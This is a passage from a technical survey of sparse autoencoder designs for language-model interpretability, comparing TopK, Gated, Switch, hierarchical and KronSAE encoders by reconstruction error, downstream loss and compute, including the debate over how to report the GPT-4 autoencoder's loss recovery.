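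Timings also depend on which steps are counted. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares four methods on eight H200 GPUs over roughly the first million tokens of a 50-million-token schedule. Timing starts once the activations are in GPU memory and the software has warmed up, and it excludes evaluation. One of the four methods runs in different software from the others, with half the batch size. Evaluation can also take significant time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about three hours on an H100 GPU to train an SAE on 300 million tokens, and another 20 to 40 minutes for each of four benchmark scores, including sparse probing.

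## TopK activation and the GPT-4 autoencoder: reconstruction error against downstream loss

Gao and colleagues chose TopK for their large SAEs, including the one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK's lead over other activation functions was larger in downstream loss than in MSE. They expressed the downstream loss of the GPT-4 SAE in two ways. The SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE inserted matched that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Researchers disagree about which kind of number papers should report.

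### Why TopK doesn't shrink activations

SAE researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but gradient descent can't minimize a count, because a small change in a latent's strength usually leaves the count unchanged. ReLU SAEs instead use an L1 penalty on the strengths, which causes the shrinkage described earlier. A TopK encoder enforces the limit directly, so its training loss doesn't need a penalty that shrinks the strengths.

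Gao and colleagues checked this on trained SAEs by freezing the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation strengths that minimized MSE. For ReLU SAEs, the best strengths were on average higher than those the encoder had produced. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. The search lowered both MSE and downstream loss, but it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

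So shrinkage can't be the whole reason why ReLU does worse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reached the same conclusion with a different design. A Gated SAE decides which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are, and the L1 penalty applies only to the decision. The team measured shrinkage with

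$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

which is 1 when no rescaling of the reconstructions would lower the error, and below 1 when they are too small. Gated SAEs scored about 1 and ReLU SAEs less. The team then took a finished ReLU SAE, kept its directions fixed and trained only a correction to its strengths. This removed the shrinkage but gained only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in loss recovered. Most of the advantage apparently comes from learning better directions.

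A reconstruction can be shorter than the original activation even without shrinkage. When $\gamma = 1$, the average squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the activations minus the average squared error. If the squared error is 19 percent of the activations' squared length, the reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, because $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. But length may not matter much for downstream loss. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, rescaling GPT-2's activations to the length of their reconstructions left the model's predictions almost unchanged.

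### TopK against ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs

The main comparison used layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. It compared TopK SAEs with alternatives including ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs. ProLU, like JumpReLU, sets activations below a threshold to zero. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties for each alternative and trained them for six or eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The alternatives generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

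At equal L0 and a width of 32,768, TopK had a lower MSE than ReLU and ProLU and about the same MSE as Gated. At a width of 131,072, it had a lower downstream loss than all three. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs also had a lower downstream loss than other SAEs with the same MSE. The team saw the same pattern on GPT-4 but was less confident in those runs.

TopK and Gated SAEs are about equally good by MSE, but TopK is better by downstream loss. TopK also needs less compute per training step. A Gated SAE runs its decoder twice during training, which adds 50 percent to the compute of a step, while the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents adds about 10 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues allowed for their method's extra compute by giving the ReLU baselines 50 percent more latents, and the Gated SAEs still did better.

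The evidence on individual latents is more mixed. TopK generally beat ReLU in Gao and colleagues' probing test. They also used Neuron to Graph, a program that explains a latent by the token patterns that trigger it. Its explanations covered over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, but slightly more of their predictions were wrong. For Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0), generally without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average than baseline latents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. At many sites the Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for the same loss recovered, so a large gain in fidelity came with little or no gain in interpretability.

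### Where MSE predicts downstream loss

The power law that Gao and colleagues found at fixed L0 links the increase in downstream loss $D$ to the MSE $M$:

$$D \approx a\,M^{b}$$

KL divergence also followed a power law. TopK follows a lower curve than the other activation functions, and a small gap between curves can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose that $b$ is 2 and that TopK's $a$ is 10 percent lower than a rival's. The rival would have to lower its MSE by about 5 percent to match TopK's downstream loss. At a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, that would take about 2.6 times as much compute, if the rival's error fell with compute as it does on the GPT-4 curve. Comparing MSE alone would not show this difference.

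The power law fails when the number of active latents changes after training. If an SAE trained with $k = 32$ runs with a slightly higher $k$, its MSE improves a little. At much higher values, the MSE gets substantially worse, but the downstream loss worsens less. Gao and colleagues call this a kind of overfitting to $k$. They could prevent it by training on the loss at $k$ plus one eighth of the loss at $4k$, though this slightly increased the error at $k$.

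MSE is also a poor guide for comparing layers, and a researcher who picks a layer by its MSE could easily pick the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, the damage from splicing in SAE reconstructions grows with every layer, while normalized MSE rises through most of the model and then drops in the last two layers. Normalized MSE is also misleading for the first token of a text. In most layers, that token's activation has more than ten times the norm of the others, and SAEs reconstruct it very well by normalized MSE. Yet replacing it with its reconstruction does more damage than replacing other tokens, probably because later tokens use it as an attention sink.

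### How 98.2 percent and 10 percent can both be true

Splicing the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues put this figure in a footnote and wrote in the main text that the loss after splicing corresponds to 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This means that a similar language model trained with a tenth of the compute would predict text about as well as GPT-4 with the SAE in place. The 10 percent figure doesn't account for the compute used to train the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites it to show how much splicing degrades the model's performance.

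A simple example from a forum discussion helps here. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with zeros. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} \approx 0.91$$

The score looks good because its baseline, the zeroed model, has a very high loss of 13. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8, so an SAE that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 20 percent.

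A rise in loss from 2 to 3 is very large. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, recalled that the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models in the open Pythia family differ in loss by roughly 0.3. Both were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger one took about seven times the compute. If every increase of 0.3 were equivalent to a sevenfold reduction in training compute, an increase of 1 would be equivalent to a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

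For GPT-4, the two figures describe the same increase in loss. They are consistent if training GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute would have raised its loss by 1.8 percent as much as zeroing does. If zeroing raised the loss by 11, as in the example, that increase would be 0.2. Language models improve so slowly with compute that reversing a small increase in loss can take a lot more compute.

### Choosing a scale for downstream loss

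The next table compares two hypothetical SAEs on the same layer of the same model. The model's loss is 2.0. Replacing the layer's activations with zeros raises it to 13.0, and replacing them with their mean raises it to 7.0. Near a loss of 2.0, each tenfold cut in pretraining compute raises the loss by 0.2.

| Scale | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after splicing | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Raw increase in cross-entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
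| Loss recovered, zeros as floor | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Loss recovered, mean as floor | 96% | 98% |
| Equivalent pretraining compute | 10% | 32% |

SAE B does much less damage, which is clear from the equivalent compute but barely visible in the loss recovered. On a single layer, the choice among these scales changes neither the ranking nor the compute multiplier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that using a different floor or raw increases would change only the numbers on the axis of their charts.

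The scale matters when a comparison covers different sites in a model. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss of 2.54 for the intact model. Zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to 19.59, but zeroing the feed-forward output raised it only to 2.69, and zeroing the attention output only to 2.57. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss would therefore recover 99.4 percent at the residual stream, 31 percent at the feed-forward layer and minus 233 percent at the attention layer. The team considers the mean activation a better baseline than zero and suggests that raw increases in loss may be more informative across sites. It switched to raw increases in its next paper. Some work still uses zeros, for example *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

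Raw increases in loss are hard to compare between language models. Delisle and Tan measured an increase of 0.081 for their SAE on GPT-2, which has a loss of 3.96 without the SAE, and 0.080 for the one on Gemma-2-9B, which has a loss of 2.88. Bushnaq argued that the same increase is much worse for a model with a low loss, because the last few tenths are the hardest to remove. By that argument, the Gemma SAE does more harm even though the two increases are almost equal.

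Of the common scales, only KL divergence can reverse a ranking, because it compares whole distributions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* points out that if splicing reshuffles the probabilities of every token except the correct one, loss recovered is still 100 percent, while KL divergence reflects the change. One reader of the post objected that some of these changes may be noise that an SAE need not reproduce. The author replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability.

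*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that discards parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token. With 64 active latents, splicing it into the language model lowers the model's cross-entropy, even though its normalized MSE is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and its KL divergence is 4.5 times as high. The paper treats the high KL divergence as a harmless result of sharper predictions. But a researcher who wants to know how the original model works should probably trust KL divergence here, since an SAE that improves the model's predictions has changed the model it was supposed to describe.

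### The forum debate

Leo Gao argued for equivalent pretraining compute as a measure in comments on the forum post for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). He doubted that replacing activations with zeros gave a sensible floor for loss recovered. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on that scale, although it can do only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can. Neel Nanda, who worked on Gated SAEs at Google DeepMind, agreed that zeros were a poor choice and preferred the mean, but did not think the choice mattered for comparing Gated and ordinary SAEs. He liked the idea of equivalent compute, but thought it would be tedious to make the scaling laws precise enough.

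His colleague Arthur Conmy added that nobody can calculate the number from the SAE alone, because the calculation also requires the losses of a series of smaller language models trained with different amounts of compute. Gao replied that small models take little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. Nanda's worry about precision is harder to dismiss. If a tenfold cut in compute raised the loss by 0.25 instead of 0.2, SAE A in the table would score 16 percent instead of 10. The conversion also uses only the average loss. GPT-4 with an SAE spliced in may still correctly answer many questions that a model trained with a tenth of the compute cannot, and fail at other tasks that the smaller model handles well.

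Bushnaq later said that the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10 percent was the best result he knew of, and guessed that most SAEs would land between 1 and 10 percent. Tracing a computation through several layers requires splicing in several SAEs at once, which could lower the figure further. He thought that many people outside the field didn't realize this because papers report loss recovered or raw losses. Gao basically agreed, and proposed also judging SAEs by whether people can find explanations that specify exactly when each latent fires.

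Nanda also accepted the criticism, but he thought an SAE could still be useful even if the model loses most of its effective compute when the SAE is spliced in, and that researchers should pay more attention to how much SAEs help with actual tasks. Other forum users had already made a similar case to Bushnaq, arguing that explaining one narrow behaviour, or monitoring a model for signs of lying, doesn't require an SAE that preserves the model's performance on all text. Bushnaq was not convinced, because almost any decomposition can reconstruct activations well on a narrow enough set of texts. If an SAE does badly on text in general, he saw little reason to believe that its latents are the variables the model computes with, or that explanations built on them would hold for new prompts.

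The two sides want different things from an SAE. The 10 percent figure is nearly irrelevant to someone who needs a latent that detects profanity, since testing the detector is enough to show whether it works. But anyone who wants to explain GPT-4's behaviour as a whole should take the figure as a serious warning, and may find that a small gain near the top of the loss recovered scale justifies a lot of compute.

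### What the unexplained error does

Gao and colleagues suspected that the floor under their MSE curves comes partly from unstructured noise in the activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map from activations to the SAE's errors on them. They called the part of the error that the map predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. On average, the map predicted about half of the error. The nonlinear error seems to be of a different kind, because new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear error.

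Both parts of the SAE's error affect the language model's performance. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues spliced in the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more for its size. This supports using MSE as a measure, since it means that removing either part of the error would help the model.

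At an L0 of about 60, the fitted curve for unexplained variance falls from 0.31 at 16,384 latents to 0.22 at about a million, and levels off at 0.186 as width increases further. The nonlinear part of the unexplained variance stays at about 0.12 throughout. If its effect on downstream loss remains proportional to its size, wider SAEs will not reduce that effect.

Later experiments also changed how the finding that SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size is interpreted. The original post had already suggested that random vectors might be an unfair comparison, because much of a random vector may point in directions that the model ignores. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that the difference disappears when the comparison uses the direction between two real activations. One of them, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), found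 that errors of ordinary SAEs affect the output much like random perturbations modelled on real activations, but that SAEs trained directly on downstream loss behave quite differently. Ordinary SAE errors are therefore probably not especially harmful for their size, which also supports using MSE to compare ordinary SAEs with one another.

Models with extreme activations may be an exception. Delisle and Tan let the dominant direction bypass the SAE and restored it exactly afterwards. This reduced the increase in loss by 0.6 to 10.6 percent in eight of nine language models, and by 44 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, although the standard SAE already explained nearly all of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B.

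## Switch autoencoders: cheaper at equal compute, worse at equal width

Even with sparse kernels, a TopK SAE has to calculate the strength of every latent for every token, which takes most of the compute in a training step. The Switch SAE avoids most of this calculation by first choosing one part of the dictionary for each token. It often reaches the same MSE with about a tenth of the training FLOPs. But it reconstructs activations worse than a TopK SAE with the same number of latents.

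### How a Switch SAE processes a token

Mudide and colleagues took the idea from mixture-of-experts language models, which run only a few of their subnetworks, or experts, for each token. In a Switch SAE with $n$ latents and $N$ experts, each expert is a TopK SAE with $n/N$ latents and its own encoder and decoder.

The router computes one score per expert and converts the scores to probabilities:

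$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}}))$$

Only the expert with the highest probability, $i^*$, then runs. If $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Gradient descent can't train the router through the choice of expert alone, just as it can't minimize L0 directly. Multiplying the expert's output by the probability the router assigns to that expert solves this, because the reconstruction error then depends smoothly on the router's weights.

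A router can easily settle on a few favourite experts and leave the others untrained. Mudide and colleagues therefore add a load-balancing term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ is the term's weight. With two experts that each get half the tokens and half the probability, $N \sum f_i P_i$ is $2 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 1$. If all tokens go to one expert with an average probability of 0.9, the value is 1.8. The term keeps tokens evenly spread across experts, and Mudide and colleagues found that it also improved reconstruction.

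With sparse kernels for the decoder, one forward pass uses the following numbers of weights per token:

$$\text{TopK: } (n + k + 1)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{Switch: } \left(\frac{n}{N} + N + k + 2\right) d$$

The encoder term $n$ is by far the largest in a TopK SAE's forward pass, so dividing it by $N$ reduces the pass's FLOPs by a factor of about $N$. A fully dense training step likewise goes from $12nd$ FLOPs to about $12nd/N$, plus a little for the router. The reduction falls further below $N$ when there are many experts and few latents. With 128 experts and $k = 32$, the forward pass takes about 70 times fewer FLOPs at 24,576 latents and about 125 times fewer at a million.

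### Two comparisons on GPT-2

Mudide and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768. Each SAE trained on about 820 million tokens (100,000 steps with batches of 8,192 tokens). L0 ranged from 8 to 128. The baselines were TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs with 24,576 latents.

At equal FLOPs, Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts had a lower MSE and a higher loss recovered than all three baselines. They reached the TopK SAE's final MSE in under 20,000 steps, a fifth of the training run. Across SAE sizes at $k = 32$, Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the compute that TopK SAEs did to reach the same MSE. On the GPT-4 curve, a tenfold compute multiplier at a millionth of the pretraining compute corresponds to an MSE only 12 percent lower.

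At equal width, with 16 to 128 experts sharing 24,576 latents, the Switch SAEs were consistently worse than TopK on MSE and loss recovered. They did best at low L0. The team suggests this is because the most important latents for a token tend to be in the same expert, so a token that needs many latents is more likely to need some from an expert that isn't running.

The other two baselines were easier to beat, but the ranking sometimes depended on the measure. The Switch SAE with 16 experts beat the Gated SAE on both measures with about a sixteenth of the compute per token, but the one with 32 experts beat it only on loss recovered. The Gated comparison is weaker evidence than the TopK one because Mudide and colleagues' Gated baseline may have needed more training or tuning. Gao and colleagues found that Gated and TopK SAEs had about the same MSE on this layer when trained on roughly 50 times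 as many tokens.

The next table applies the formulas to these SAEs at $k = 32$. The memory column covers the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's two running averages at 32-bit precision.

| SAE | Total latents | Weights used per token | Memory for weights and optimizer | Memory for one batch of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 24,576 | 18.9 million | 0.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Switch, 8 experts, equal FLOPs | 196,608 | 18.9 million | 4.8 GB | 0.8 GB |
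| Switch, 16 experts, equal width | 24,576 | 1.2 million | 0.6 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Switch, 128 experts, equal width | 24,576 | 0.3 million | 0.6 GB | 0.006 GB |

On GPT-2, the extra memory for the equal-FLOPs version is readily available. For an SAE with 16 million latents, like the one trained on GPT-4, eight times as many weights would be a serious obstacle, although spreading the experts over several GPUs could help. The equal-width version needs no extra memory for weights and greatly reduces the memory for strengths, which often fill a GPU's memory first.

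Actual training time may not fall as much as the FLOP count. One reader of the original training code noticed that it appeared to run every expert on every token and then mask out all but one. Such code produces the same SAE as code that skips the unused experts, so the quality scores remain valid, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

### A small loss of variance and a large loss of performance

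Mudide and colleagues also compared the two designs at other places in the model. In the residual stream, switching from TopK to Switch barely changed either variance explained or loss recovered. The output of the feed-forward layer (MLP) at layer 2 of GPT-2 was different:

| SAE on layer 2 MLP outputs | Variance explained | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered | Loss not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
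| TopK | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.888 | 0.112 |
| Switch | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.701 | 0.299 |

The Switch SAE leaves almost 30 percent of the loss unrecovered, compared with 11 percent for the TopK SAE, even though the two score equally well on variance explained.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the measures comes from the scale. Normalized MSE doubles and the unrecovered loss rises by a factor of 2.7, both large deteriorations. Three decimals are too few for variance explained at this level, because the rounded values are compatible with an error that hardly changed and with one that grew almost fivefold.

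A dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan describe could be why the variance explained is so high. If one direction held 99 percent of the variance and both SAEs reconstructed it perfectly, they would leave 10 and 20 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, which would fit the losses much better.

Loss recovered also distorts the comparison, but in the opposite direction, because zeroing a single feed-forward output usually raises the loss only slightly. If zeroing raised the loss by 0.15 at this layer of GPT-2, as it did in Gemma-7B, the drop in loss recovered from 0.888 to 0.701 would correspond to an increase in loss of only 0.028. On a residual stream where zeroing raises the loss by 17, as in Gemma, the same increase would lower loss recovered by less than 0.002. The stability of the residual-stream scores is therefore only partly reassuring, because it results partly from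 a scale that makes increases in loss look small.

We can't tell from these numbers whether Switch SAEs make more harmful errors than TopK SAEs with the same MSE. A TopK SAE with a normalized MSE of 0.002 might also recover only 70 percent of the loss at this layer. In that case, MSE and downstream loss would give the same compute multiplier. Testing this would require a worse TopK SAE, such as a narrower one with the same L0, whose MSE matches the Switch SAE's.

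### Copies of the same latent in different experts

Suppose a language model has a feature for text inside brackets. Brackets occur in contracts, computer code and film reviews, and the router may send tokens from these texts to different experts. Each of these experts then needs its own bracket latent, because a token can't use latents from an expert that isn't running.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, researchers usually detect such duplication by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Mudide and colleagues found that about 5 to 10 percent of the latents in their Switch SAEs were near-copies of others.

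These copies barely affect MSE per FLOP. Only one expert runs per token, so two copies in different experts never fire together. They therefore add no arithmetic and don't use up an extra place in the $k$ active latents. They affect the error only by taking up places in the dictionary that other latents could have filled, and this effect is small. In the joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, removing a tenth of 100,000 latents at $k = 32$ raises normalized MSE by less than 1 percent. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, exact duplication explains little of the Switch SAE's deficit at equal width. The restriction to one expert per token probably matters more.

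The copies are more of a nuisance for someone using the dictionary. If eight experts each have a bracket latent and get equal shares of the bracketed text, each copy detects only an eighth of it. Anyone who wants to monitor or suppress the feature has to find all eight. Automated interpretability scores don't reveal the problem, because eight copies of a clear latent can all score well.

Mudide and colleagues ran an automated interpretability test. At equal width, the language model judge correctly identified more of the passages on which latents fired for Switch SAEs than for TopK SAEs, but fewer of the passages on which they didn't fire. Routing may contribute to these false positives, since a latent's description can fit a passage that the router sends to another expert.

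Which design looks more interpretable depends on the mix of passages. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 60 percent of firing passages and 90 percent of silent ones for TopK, and 65 and 85 percent for Switch. With equal numbers of both kinds, each design scores 0.75. With ten silent passages and four firing ones, TopK scores 0.81 and Switch 0.79. If three quarters of the passages are firing ones, Switch scores 0.70 and TopK 0.675. Mudide and colleagues concluded that the latents were about as interpretable as those of other SAEs, which seems fair, but a single accuracy figure could have made either design look more interpretable.

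### Running several experts at once

One remedy for duplication is to let each token use more than one expert, as Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) do with the Scale SAE in *Beyond Redundancy*. The router selects two, four or eight experts, and the TopK step picks the strongest latents across all of them. Copies of a latent in two selected experts then compete for the same active slots, which probably makes the SAE less likely to learn them. The single-expert version had many latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another latent, and the versions with several experts had far fewer.

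Scale SAE also splits each expert's encoder weights into their average over the latents and each latent's deviation from it, and learns a factor that enlarges the deviations. An ordinary encoder could represent the same weights, so any benefit must come from easier training. With 16 active experts, the factor reduced MSE by an average of 10.9 percent and raised loss recovered by 1.75 percent.

Xu and colleagues claim gains for Scale SAE on MSE, loss recovered, automated interpretability and redundancy. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, its MSE was 37 to 43 percent lower than the next-best method's. Its loss recovered was only comparable to TopK's, slightly lower at an L0 of 4 or less and higher from 8 upwards. The team measured the large MSE gains on ordinary web text but reported loss recovered for the main comparison on biomedical exam questions.

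The bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues matched FLOPs by giving the TopK and Gated SAEs only 768 latents, while Scale SAE had 24,576. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so these baselines had no more latents than dimensions and couldn't represent the larger set of features that SAEs are meant to find. The match also isn't exact, because a router for 256 experts uses a third as many weights as the active experts' encoders, and the dense baselines have no router.

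In this comparison, the Switch SAE did not beat even the 768-latent TopK SAE, which is hard to reconcile with Mudide and colleagues' results. Both teams trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts and 24,576 latents for 100,000 steps on layer 8 of GPT-2, and Mudide and colleagues found that theirs recovered more loss than a Gated SAE of the same width. Xu and colleagues report that their single-expert SAEs trained unstably, so a poorly trained Switch SAE may explain part of Scale SAE's lead. The evidence that using several experts reduces duplication is more convincing than the reported size of the MSE gain.

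### Experts with a meaning of their own

The experts in a Switch SAE save compute, and the latents within one expert need not be related. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, instead attach a small expert to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. The general latents do the routing: when one such as "marriage" fires, its expert can add a single, more specific latent, such as "divorce" or "engagement". Each expert works in a space of only four or eight dimensions and adds little arithmetic.

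The team trained these hierarchical SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs explained more variance and had lower downstream loss than standard SAEs at every width tested, and the version with 64 specific latents per expert matched a standard SAE that used four times as much compute. They also showed less feature absorption and used more similar sets of latents for the same sentence in different languages. Between English and French, the sets of the eight strongest latents differed by 8.4 entries on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. Sets with no overlap would differ by 16.

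The fourfold saving should be corrected for L0. Each of the 32 general latents comes with one specific latent, so up to 64 latents are active at once, compared with 32 in the standard SAE. As shown earlier, doubling L0 can by itself look like a ninefold saving on the GPT-4 curve. The advantage here should be smaller, because each specific latent has to come from a group of 16 or 64, but a standard SAE with $k = 64$ would have been a useful second baseline. The gains in absorption and agreement across languages are harder to explain by L0, so they are better evidence for the design than the claimed saving. Muchane and colleagues didn't analyze compute in detail.

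Some language models already contain a router. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) uses the one in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects eight of 128 experts for each token. Each expert has its own dictionary of 512 latents, and the SAE uses only the selected experts' dictionaries, with up to four active latents in each. For each token, the encoder therefore computes the strengths of 4,096 of the 65,536 latents, and the SAE doesn't have to learn any routing.

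After training on ten million tokens, this SAE explained 51.8 percent of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of latents, grouped by the rank the router gave each expert, explained 48.1 percent, even though it could choose from all 65,536. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled the assignment of experts to dictionaries for every text, the explained variance fell to 38.7 percent. So the model's routing contains information that helps reconstruction. Part of the benefit is geometric. Each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows down where its output lies.

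Bistras and Johnson measured the gain only in variance explained, not in downstream loss, interpretability or duplication, and their training run was very short, at ten million tokens. Although the smaller encoder calculated a sixteenth as many strengths as the control's encoder, training took 10 to 12 percent more chip time. They haven't identified the cause, but they suspect that the extra time comes from sending tokens to their dictionaries, the many small matrix multiplications, and an optimizer that still updates every weight.

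## Encoders that compute less or more: factorized encoders, matching pursuit and sparse coding

A Switch SAE saves compute by skipping most of the dictionary for each token. Other designs keep the whole dictionary available and change how the encoder calculates the latents' strengths. KronSAE reduces the compute needed by sharing parts of this calculation between latents. Sparse coding, deeper encoders and matching pursuit use more compute on each token to try to choose better latents.

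### How KronSAE builds latents from pairs

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*, aimed at the encoder's forward pass, the one large computation that sparse kernels can't skip. KronSAE divides its latents into $h$ groups called heads. Each head has two small matrices, $P$ with $m$ rows and $Q$ with $n$ rows, and multiplies the activation by both:

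$$p = \text{ReLU}(Px), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(Qx)$$

The head then makes one latent from every pair of an entry in $p$ and an entry in $q$:

$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\,q_j}$$

A latent is zero unless both of its parts are positive, so the pairing works like a logical AND. Each of the $h$ heads has $mn$ pairs, so the SAE has $F = hmn$ latents ($n$ is no longer the width here). TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents across all heads, and the decoder has a separate direction for each latent, as in a standard SAE.

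Suppose a head computes $p = (4, 0)$ and $q = (9, 1, 0)$. Taking the square root of each pairwise product gives its six latents strengths of 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Without the square root, the two nonzero strengths would be 36 and 4, and doubling the activation would quadruple them. In a run with 32,768 latents, the explained variance was 83.4 percent with the square root and 82.7 percent with the plain product.

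On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 dimensions, a TopK encoder with 32,768 latents computes one projection per latent, which takes 50.3 million multiplications per token. A KronSAE of the same width, with 2,048 heads and $m = n = 4$, computes $h(m+n) = 16{,}384$ projections, which takes 25.2 million. Combining the pairs adds only 32,768 operations that each take little compute. In general, KronSAE computes $1/m + 1/n$ times as many projections as a TopK encoder of the same width.

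The shared parts are often hard to interpret on their own. One entry of $p$ responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual matters. Pairing it with an entry of $q$ for regions and directions gave a latent for geographical directions, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality and consciousness. Not every pair behaves like a logical AND. Pairing the same entry of $p$ with an entry of $q$ for names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither part suggests.

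### Whether the saved compute pays for the lost variance

Larger heads save more arithmetic but reconstruct worse. Kurochkin and colleagues measured the following values with a budget of a billion tokens:

| Latents | $m$, $n$ | Projections | Share of a TopK encoder's projections | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 2, 4 | 24,576 | 75% | 0.834 |
| 32,768 | 4, 8 | 12,288 | 37.5% | 0.822 |
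| 65,536 | 2, 4 | 49,152 | 75% | 0.844 |
| 65,536 | 4, 8 | 24,576 | 37.5% | 0.835 |

Halving the number of projections raises normalized MSE by 6 to 7 percent. The two SAEs with 24,576 projections explain almost the same share of the variance, although one has twice as many latents. In these runs, reconstruction seems to depend more on the number of projections than on the number of latents, so treating a KronSAE as equivalent to a TopK SAE of the same width would be misleading.

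The first version of the paper presented the compute saving as the main result. It compared the designs at equal FLOPs, so KronSAE, which needs fewer FLOPs per token, could be trained on more tokens. On Qwen, with the compute that a TopK SAE needs for 100 million tokens, KronSAE explained up to 4.3 percent more variance. Its lead fell to 0.8 percent with the compute for 500 million tokens, and it only matched TopK with the compute for a billion. KronSAE did better on Pythia-1.4B at the two larger amounts of compute. The lead on Qwen would be expected to shrink if the benefit comes from extra tokens, because these help less as an SAE approaches convergence. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 8 billion tokens, far beyond the range of this test.

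The FLOP formula also leaves out the compute for collecting the extra activations. Assuming the Gemma-2-2B budget given earlier and ideal sparse kernels, a KronSAE that halves the encoder's arithmetic and trains on twice as many tokens would need about 1.9 times the total compute of the TopK SAE, unless it can reuse stored activations.

The current version presents the compute saving as a side benefit. It claims that, at budgets of 250 million and one billion tokens, the method uses over 40 percent fewer encoder FLOPs and reduces variance explained by less than 1 percent. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much compute it would take to recover the lost variance.

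As an illustration, suppose that a TopK SAE has a normalized MSE of 0.27 and a KronSAE with 40 percent less compute has 0.28, one percentage point worse. On OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, which has a floor of 0.09, lowering the error from 0.28 to 0.27 multiplies the compute by

$$\left(\frac{0.28 - 0.09}{0.27 - 0.09}\right)^{1/0.084} \approx 1.9$$

KronSAE starts with 0.6 times the baseline's compute, so it would end up using about 14 percent more than the baseline ($0.6 \times 1.9 \approx 1.14$).

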